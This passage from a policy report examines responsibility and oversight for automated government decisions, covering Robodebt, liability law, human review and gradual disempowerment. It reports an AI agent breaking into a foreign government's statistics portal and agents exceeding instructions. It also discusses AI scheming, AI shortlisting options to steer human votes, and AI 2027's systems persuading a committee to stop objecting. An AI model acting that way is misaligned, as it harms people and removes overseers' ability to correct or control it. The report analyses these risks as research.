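Most of the detailed inquiries also concern fixed rules or older statistical models. They are good evidence of how institutions use a system that can accuse people with little effort, but weaker evidence about AI agents, which can read a claimant's explanation and choose their own next step. An AI agent might have noticed that the woman in the averaging example had lost her job, but it might also have written her a persuasive letter explaining a debt that didn't exist.

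An institution could learn more by investigating before anything goes wrong. For example, independent reviewers could recheck a random sample of decisions every month, some made by software and some by staff. The sample would include decisions about people who never complained, as Michigan's 2017 review did, and the reviewers would count correct decisions as well as errors.

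## Who is responsible for a decision made by an AI system

The official inquiries could usually name people who had known that a system was faulty and kept using it. Philosophers have asked about a harder case, in which everyone took reasonable care and the software still caused harm. Some think it would then be unfair to hold anyone responsible, and call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

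*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the rule that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict and control the results, and is responsible for them. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

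A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer supplied the learning method, but the elevator has since changed its own settings using data from this building, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the result. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer may know how often its elevators fail, but Matthias thinks that isn't enough to determine who is responsible for a particular failure.

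Supervision won't always help, because the machine may have more information than its supervisor or act too fast for her. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. The program is needed because no pathologist is available to check every diagnosis. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Society has always had some accidents like this and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance, but Matthias worries that they will become common.

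*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) makes an argument about AI agents similar to one Robert Sparrow first made about autonomous weapons. According to this argument, the responsible party must be the developer, the user or the AI system, but the developer and user lack control over what an autonomous system does, and it makes no sense to blame software, so nobody is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends this argument to criminal law, where software has neither legal personhood nor intent, and concludes that an AI agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

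Matthias's argument doesn't apply to every automated decision. Australian officials chose income averaging, and the Robodebt software did exactly that. The argument applies better to AI agents, although most of the language models inside them, unlike the elevator in his example, don't keep learning during use. An agent's actions still depend on the emails, files and web pages it comes across, which nobody can list beforehand.

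### Holding the deployer responsible

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), makes the deflationist case with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy. She has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment, but most people would hold her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive.

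According to the chapter, a person is responsible for a harm if she helped to cause it, made her own decision, and knew or should have known that this kind of harm might follow, even if she had no control over what happened afterwards. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. He had a form of control because he could have left the weapon switched off.

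This reply works well for whoever chose to use the system, but in an institution that often isn't the person operating it. The officer in the benefits office didn't buy the system, and she might lose her job if she refused to use it. The person in the epileptic driver's position is the department head who bought the system or the minister who ordered its use.

The reply also covers only harms that someone could have foreseen, and the chapter accepts that a gap may remain for harms that no one could. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Any department should expect that an AI agent might bill someone for a debt she doesn't owe. Before June 2026, few people would have predicted that an AI agent researching medical spending would break into a foreign government's statistics portal, but a company that runs a similar system today can't call such a breach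 unforeseeable.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He means responsibility as owing someone an answer, which doesn't require being at fault. On his account, a person owes an answer for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck owes the parents an explanation, and people would think badly of him if he said the death had nothing to do with him. If an autonomous lorry kills the child, its programmers, testers, interface designers and users, and the regulators who approved it, may all owe the parents an explanation.

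Kiener allows an explanation as short as "I did my best, but I failed". But a claimant wrongly billed $100 also wants her money back, and if six people each owe her an explanation, each may expect one of the others to pay.

An institution can avoid this by deciding in advance who will pay for errors and correct them. Australian bills do so when they name the position that is ultimately responsible for a computer's decisions. The person in that position may have had no control over the claimant's case, so it would be unfair to treat her as guilty. Making her department repay the money and correct the software is easier to defend, because the department chose to use the software and Parliament set the terms.

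The handbook chapter also argues that a gap, if one exists, need not be a moral disaster. Punishment is partly meant to prevent the same wrong from happening again, and an engineer may be able to do that by repairing the system. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are good. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, wrong somebody either way, and a machine could spare a person the burden of making them. But the hospital would still have to tell the family of the patient who was refused the bed how the machine ranked patients, and somebody must have approved that ranking.

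A gap in responsibility seems most real when nobody can find the AI system's owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes AI agents that keep operating after their owners die, or whose owners hide behind anonymous shell companies. A government department that uses its own software doesn't create this problem, but it might have to deal with such an agent as an applicant or a supplier.

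### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish points out that people may misplace responsibility even when there is no gap in responsibility. She calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the operator closest to the accident can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it.

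*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system mistakenly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who said the technology hadn't failed and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

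The detective deserves some of the blame because he could have investigated more carefully, but he did not choose to give the police a tool that was nearly always wrong. If the institution disciplines only him, it keeps the tool and will probably make another mistaken arrest. The benefits officer with 200 files a day is in a similar position, because her signature makes her the obvious person to blame for a false debt she had no time to detect.

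### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the best-known rule on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

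The word "solely" seems to let an organisation escape the rule by having a person sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this report's terms, Article 22 still applies when a bank has formal authority to ignore the score but the score has the real authority. The court didn't specify how strong the influence must be, so there will be disputes about loan officers who depart from the score in, say, one case in ten.

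An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If an organisation claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must see the material and decide what to disclose. For the claimant in the benefits office, a useful explanation might be that she would have owed nothing if her employer had recorded $150 instead of $350.

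The EU's AI Act puts duties on the people who build and use a system, and these apply before anyone complains. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

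These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. Until then, people challenging an automated decision will mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

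In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. These generally allow significant automated decisions, but set stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and ask a person to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so approving a system's output without reviewing it shouldn't count as involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what does count.

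Most of these safeguards take effect only after someone complains. Many of the people whom Michigan falsely accused of fraud never appealed. A right to human intervention would have done little for them unless they had known about it and used it in time.

### Australian and American law

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions in Australia. It wanted departments to explain their systems in plain language, give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

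From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially contribute to. This will help journalists and researchers find automated systems. A claimant may still not learn that software decided her own case, because the policy only describes kinds of decisions.

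The United States has no general federal statute like Article 22. But its constitution forbids the government to take away a person's property, which can include their benefits, without due process. This usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to make mistakes and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Automation can change each of these factors. A high error rate strengthens the case for a hearing, but holding one for each of 40,000 people would be expensive.

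Due process claims can lead to compensation. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people whom the state's unemployment agency had accused through its MiDAS software could seek damages under the state constitution. The agency settled a few months later.

Constitutional due process generally binds only governments, so people who challenge companies have to use other laws. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools. Workday wasn't the employer, but in July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it, which could make it liable alongside them. In 2025 the court allowed the age claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software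 had discriminated, but suppliers can no longer assume that only their customers are responsible.

Several states have restricted automated health insurance denials. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, taking the patient's own circumstances into account. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

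Arizona's wording is aimed at near-instant signatures like those Cigna's doctors gave. It will be difficult to enforce unless regulators can see how long each review took and which files the doctor opened. States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, the federally funded private plans at issue in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict program, so these laws would not apply to many of the denials that led to calls for reform.

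### Liability for AI agents

Courts have rejected companies' attempts to avoid responsibility for what their AI systems say. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business.

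These cases concerned statements that a company published on its own service. Liability is harder to assign when an AI agent does something its owner neither asked for nor wanted. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Blycha and colleagues note that courts require the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. They conclude that publicised incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions make it difficult for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. This is close to the handbook chapter's reasoning about the epileptic driver.

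A negligence rule can still leave victims without compensation. Suppose a company's AI agent causes $30,000 of harm a year on average, and the only effective precaution costs $50,000. A court might well find it reasonable not to take the precaution, and the victims would then bear the $30,000. Under strict liability, which doesn't require fault, the company would pay them. The company still wouldn't buy the precaution, but it would have to count the harm as a cost of using the agent, and might use it less.

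Whether deployers should face strict liability is unsettled. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents unless they can trace each action and insure against the risk. They propose a public registry that ties every AI agent to an identified person or company. This would help with ownerless systems only if other organisations refused to deal with unregistered ones. It would not settle how to divide a loss among the office that gave an AI agent its goal, the contractor that set it up and the company that trained the model.

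American law seems least certain about the liability of the company that developed the AI model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds important gaps in liability, especially for these developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also argues that the law needs to change before lawsuits can restrain them. These doubts matter because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress was drafting bills on the subject in October 2026.

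California is testing the existing law in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI built and ran the AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so there is little doubt which company to sue in a case like that. The EU has extended its rules on defective products to software. Under the new directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The manufacturer of a learning elevator therefore can't assume, as Matthias's argument would suggest, that its responsibility ended at delivery.

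### Whether human oversight works

Many of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Insist that a person keeps discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact cases |
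| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

His main objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewers with real discretion often override good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, overestimated how often facial recognition matches were correct by a factor of about three. None of the documents precisely defined "meaningful" oversight, and the measures they suggested have done poorly in tests. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

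The evidence since 2022 mostly supports Green, but it is less one-sided than his conclusion. Angelova and colleagues found that a small minority of the bail judges they studied improved on the algorithm. In Michigan, fraud findings that involved staff held up more often than those made by software alone, though many were still wrong and the two sets of cases may have differed. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Human review can therefore be much better than no review but still far less effective than the law assumes.

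Green's other objection is that a promise of oversight makes people accept systems they should reject. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it. Agencies can also promote a system and then play down its role, as Austria's employment service did when it praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a second opinion.

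This objection would hold even if reviewers caught every mistake the software made. Robodebt officers could have checked the arithmetic on every notice and found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the method of averaging. Only someone with the power to question the whole scheme could have stopped it.

### Making agencies justify a system first

Green would move most of the scrutiny to the time before an agency adopts a system. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a public report to justify using an algorithm at all. It must rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the system is, which Green thinks include facial recognition by the police. For other uses, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

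| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the algorithm, and monitoring the results after launch. The second stage is approval by the public or by an elected body. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

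In the benefits office, software might calculate repayments once the claimant and her employer agree on her wages, while an officer would decide whether to waive the debt. Green would keep software away from discretionary decisions because algorithms follow predetermined rules. That reason is weaker for an AI agent that can read a letter about a hospital stay and treat the case differently. The public may still want an accountable official to make such decisions, which would be a reason to reserve them for people, but one based on legitimacy rather than on what software can do.

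His proposal would also require more evidence for a new system than for the procedure it replaces. If officers working alone make mistakes in a fifth of cases and the software would make half as many, a two-year approval process also harms the people affected by the extra mistakes made in the meantime. An agency could reduce this problem by measuring its existing error rate in the same report.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

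Other researchers would rather improve the reviewer's role than give up on it, and Green leaves open whether they will succeed. One option is to make the officer record a preliminary decision before she sees the software's recommendation, which has improved judgements in some experiments. Another is to give her information that helps her decide without recommending an answer. Some agencies already train their staff, or require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override.

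Requiring officers to give reasons when they disagree with a recommendation could easily backfire. If they have to fill out a form and talk to their boss to disagree, but can agree with one click, a busy officer has another reason to agree. An agency that wants reasons should also ask for them in a random sample of cases where officers accepted the recommendation.

Green doubts that any redesign can fully succeed, because of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. Agencies adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This argument is strong when the officer and the software look at the same evidence, but weaker when the officer knows something the software doesn't. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment benefited from seeing the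 patient's history but not from seeing the AI system's predictions. A reviewer who calls the claimant may therefore add more than one who rereads the payroll record.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims. American administrative law developed partly to control such agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what we can learn from this law about using AI systems to help govern AI, for example to decide which risks a company should test for. Much of his answer would also apply to other institutions, such as a benefits office.

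One proposal starts by limiting the authority given to AI systems, by analogy with how Congress delegates power to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. Similarly, an AI system would receive authority for a specific purpose, and people would largely keep control of decisions such as the military use of autonomous AI. An instruction to "recover overpayments" would be too vague, but an office could authorise an AI agent to propose repayment plans for undisputed debts under $500.

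Agencies must also give their actual reasons for a decision, not ones they made up afterwards. A judge may not know enough chemistry to say whether a pollution limit is right, but she can check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. Caputo thinks that people could hold AI systems to the same standard, and perhaps a higher one, since researchers can examine a model's internal workings and written reasoning in a way that courts can't examine an official's mind. The written reasoning helps only if it led to the decision. A model that can write a convincing defence of a correct debt can probably write one for a false debt.

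Independent review helps enforce both requirements. Courts can strike down a decision if the agency exceeded its powers or ignored important evidence. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent a system from deciding the limits of its own authority.

Caputo's remaining safeguard is public participation. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. People affected by a rule often know things the agency doesn't. A shift worker, for example, could have told the Australian government that her income varied from fortnight to fortnight. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law won't fit every problem in governing AI.

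In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) disputes a more optimistic 2026 essay by Caputo, who argued that AI could make bureaucracy easier to understand. Broughel objects that agencies often make their real decisions outside the public process, which they treat as a formality. AI can improve the documents an agency produces without changing what its officials want. An agency that has already decided could use AI to write longer analyses, answer critics better and build a more convincing record for the courts.

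He also expects AI to damage public participation. A detailed comment used to take time and often a lawyer, so its quality suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal offices, almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive change in their rules. If anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with little time or money, officials may start to ignore them all, and people with real knowledge will stop writing. Fraud was already a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated.

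In a short reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need better incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, courts and the public could use AI themselves to examine what agencies do. For instance, a claimants' charity might use it to search thousands of decisions for a pattern that no single appeal would reveal, but only if the agency had to release them.

Robodebt supports Broughel's argument about incentives. The department already had good reasons to stop the scheme, but it had also promised savings. Better explanations from the software would not have changed that incentive to continue.

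His objection is strongest against the safeguards that rely on documents, such as giving reasons and inviting comments. It is weaker against a firm limit on what a system may do, such as a cap on the debts it can issue without an officer. It doesn't apply when reviewers decide a sample of cases again from the original evidence, without reading the agency's justification. Michigan discovered most of its false accusations roughly this way.

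## Why researchers study near-term delegation as well as superintelligence

Most safeguards in administrative law depend on judges, legislators or voters being able to change what an agency does. Some researchers worry that institutions will slowly destroy this ability by delegating one decision after another to AI systems, even if each delegation makes sense by itself. Others give priority to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, because such a system might take control before anyone could respond.

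Neither near-term delegation nor superintelligence has yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence consists of arguments, formal models and expert judgement. An argument can show what would follow if its premises were true, and a model can turn a vague worry into something measurable. Surveys show what experts believe, but expert belief is weaker evidence when the event has no precedent. None of these methods can establish how likely a catastrophe is.

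### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over their institutions because AI replaces them in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests, though nothing guarantees that they will.
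2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful conduct, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and then use the laws to become wealthier.
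6. If several systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument rests mainly on the idea that institutions look after people partly because they need them. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so companies have to both pay people and please them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In Köbis and colleagues' die experiment, human delegates refused to cooperate far more often than AI systems did.

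Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens more because they need less tax from them. The comparison supports the argument only partly, because Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway still needed people to run its offices, police and army, so its experience can't show what happens when a state no longer needs people for those jobs either.

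Competition would drive the change. A company that checks every AI decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy or army may fall behind one that puts AI in charge. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions correctly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it would not be enough to make individual AI systems do what their designers want, which is the main aim of AI alignment research.

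The result of delegating institutional decisions to AI systems might not look like a disaster at first. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Neither temporary delegation nor dependence on technology qualifies. Robodebt was a serious injustice, but it wasn't an early case of permanent disempowerment by this standard, because a court case ended it. The official inquiries can illustrate how people lose influence over a decision, but they don't directly support the last premise.

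Three steps seem especially uncertain: that AI will replace people in most of these roles, that institutions will then neglect them, and that people will fail to reverse the change. A reader who gave each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent, which is much too high to ignore. But the argument doesn't establish these probabilities, and people's guesses vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

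### Whether people would stop it

Institutions can restrain one another. If AI destroyed most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for money while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Citizens would therefore lose a means of holding it to account when they most needed it.

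They add that the links between institutions can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence governments and popular culture. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also shows that a society can correct itself. The correction was slow and depended on doctors, officials and voters whom the industry couldn't replace.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument treats people as onlookers. He thinks the argument includes plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise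 than the machine-breakers did.

He also doubts that the outcome would be the same in every country. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government tightly controls how companies use the technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as global, which requires a similar outcome in all three.

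These objections are strong against the idea that disempowerment will happen automatically, but Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that, since they think people can still intervene. They also partly answer the objection about resistance by arguing that a government with AI-run police and surveillance could predict protests and stop them early. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The objection about differences between countries depends on whether a cautious country could stay cautious while a less cautious rival grew richer and better armed, and neither paper has data that could answer this.

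*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without one, they may not notice the loss of control until after it has happened.

### RAND's model of who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), by two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, proposes such a framework. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. The coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

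They measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people lose influence. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power alongside people. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options people get to choose from.

Suppose a five-person committee decides by majority vote which debts a benefits department should pursue. The table shows what happens if the department abolishes two seats or gives some seats to AI systems that always vote alike.

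| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Fewest people needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 groups of three people | 3 |
| Three people, with two seats abolished | 3 groups of two people | 2 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 groups made up of one person and both AI systems; 1 group of all three people | 1 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 1 group made up of the three AI systems | 0 |

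With two AI systems on the committee, people still hold three of the five seats. But if the AI systems vote together, they need only one person's vote for a majority, so people can outvote them only when all three agree. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the committee's decision matches the AI systems' vote seven times out of eight. It matches each person's vote 62.5 per cent of the time, down from about 69 per cent on the all-human committee.

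This depends on the AI systems voting alike. If they voted independently, each would have the same influence as a person. Two systems running on the same model might well agree most of the time, so a department would have to examine their voting records as well as count seats to know how much influence it had given away.

Giving a third seat to AI leaves the two remaining people with no influence at all, even though it looks like another small step. The committee has then reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The harm comes from who that coalition includes and excludes, not from there being only one. A committee of five people that required unanimity would also have only one minimal coalition, but it would contain everybody. The three measures therefore have to be considered together.

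An AI system that controls the agenda can determine the outcome even when only people vote. Suppose that five people must choose among ten proposals, and an AI system shortlists three. The system favours a proposal that every member would rank sixth. It shortlists that one with the proposals they would rank eighth and ninth, and all five members vote for the system's favourite. The minutes record a unanimous human decision, although every member would have preferred any of five proposals they never saw.

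Real members would disagree, but the AI system would need only three of them to prefer its favourite to the other options on the list. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) therefore separates the power to select options from the power to act on them, and treats selection as a function that turns a situation into a set of options. An AI agent that controls this function can decisively influence decisions even if people can veto everything it proposes.

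The model's arithmetic is reliable once someone knows who can settle a decision and who votes alike, but those are the hardest facts to establish in a real institution. The officer who signs 200 notices a day belongs to a decisive coalition on paper, so auditors who counted signatures would find her office entirely under human control, even if she has little real influence over the decisions.

The model also doesn't predict whether or how quickly institutions will approach the terminal state. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from that state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complicated and expensive. These reasons are plausible, but they are judgements about institutions and don't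 follow from the mathematics.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes two kinds of handoff that people often confuse. In a trust handoff, AI systems become able to do serious harm if they choose to, so people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them.

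A trust handoff can happen without a decision handoff, and vice versa. The benefits office makes a small trust handoff if it gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its payment system, because the agent could divert money even if officers carefully decide every claim. The office makes a small decision handoff if it instead lets the agent waive debts of up to $100, while a separate program caps the total it can waive each day. The agent then makes real decisions but can do little damage.

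On a larger scale, the draft compares a decision handoff to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. In AI 2027, the main trust handoff comes in September 2027, when a company lets thousands of copies of an AI system design their own successor. In one version of the scenario, the decision handoff follows in July 2028. A human committee still has formal authority over the AI systems, but it has stopped objecting because the systems persuaded it to back down every time it objected.

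The AI Futures Project expects the people in charge of powerful AI to trust it too early and to let it make decisions too late. They might let AI systems run their own data centres and improve themselves while there was still a serious chance that the systems were scheming, which means pretending to share people's goals to gain power. They might also insist on a human in the loop long after people had stopped improving the decisions. The world would then risk an AI takeover without getting much of the benefit of better decisions.

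The group calls this a "hot take" and says it isn't confident, and the evidence from today's institutions is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI system outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse, which fits the worry about acting too late. But Michigan let its software make fraud findings much too early. Keeping decisions with people for longer could also be reasonable. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie or steal, and still reject her because she would take the charity in a direction the board disliked.

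Commenters on the draft objected that its terms are imprecise, particularly "trust handoff". A company's employees could destroy it if they all conspired, yet nobody describes hiring them as a trust handoff. The draft also counts relying on many different AI systems to watch one another as a trust handoff, because those systems might all conspire. Under that definition, someone who says people should never hand over trust and someone who thinks they inevitably will might want exactly the same safeguards. And unless people can tell what counts as a trust handoff, they can't show that a forecast of when one will happen was wrong.

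The critic who made most of these points would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks work, and whether power lies with one AI system or several competing ones. Those questions seem easier for an institution to answer. The draft's author was persuaded enough by the comparison with employees to ask for better terminology, but maintained that the concepts can be tested. The distinction is still useful in argument, because a promise that people will make all the important decisions answers only half the question.

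Another commenter suggested adding an "epistemic handoff". A president who makes every decision herself, but always from one AI system's briefings, may be handing over decisions without realising it. This is close to RAND's agenda control, except that the system shapes what she believes as well as which options she sees.

### Reasons to study delegation now

The simplest reason to study near-term delegation is that it has already begun. Governments are buying AI agents, and programmers let them work unattended. If researchers wait for more capable systems to study, institutions will form their oversight habits without researchers' input.

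Near-term delegation can also do serious harm without very capable AI. Robodebt's central mistake was a simple division calculation. In the gradual disempowerment argument, AI has to be good and cheap enough to replace people, but no system has to outwit humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes sudden threats from AI seriously, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he writes that gradual disempowerment would still be a major problem if humanity survived them, and that he knows of no good solution.

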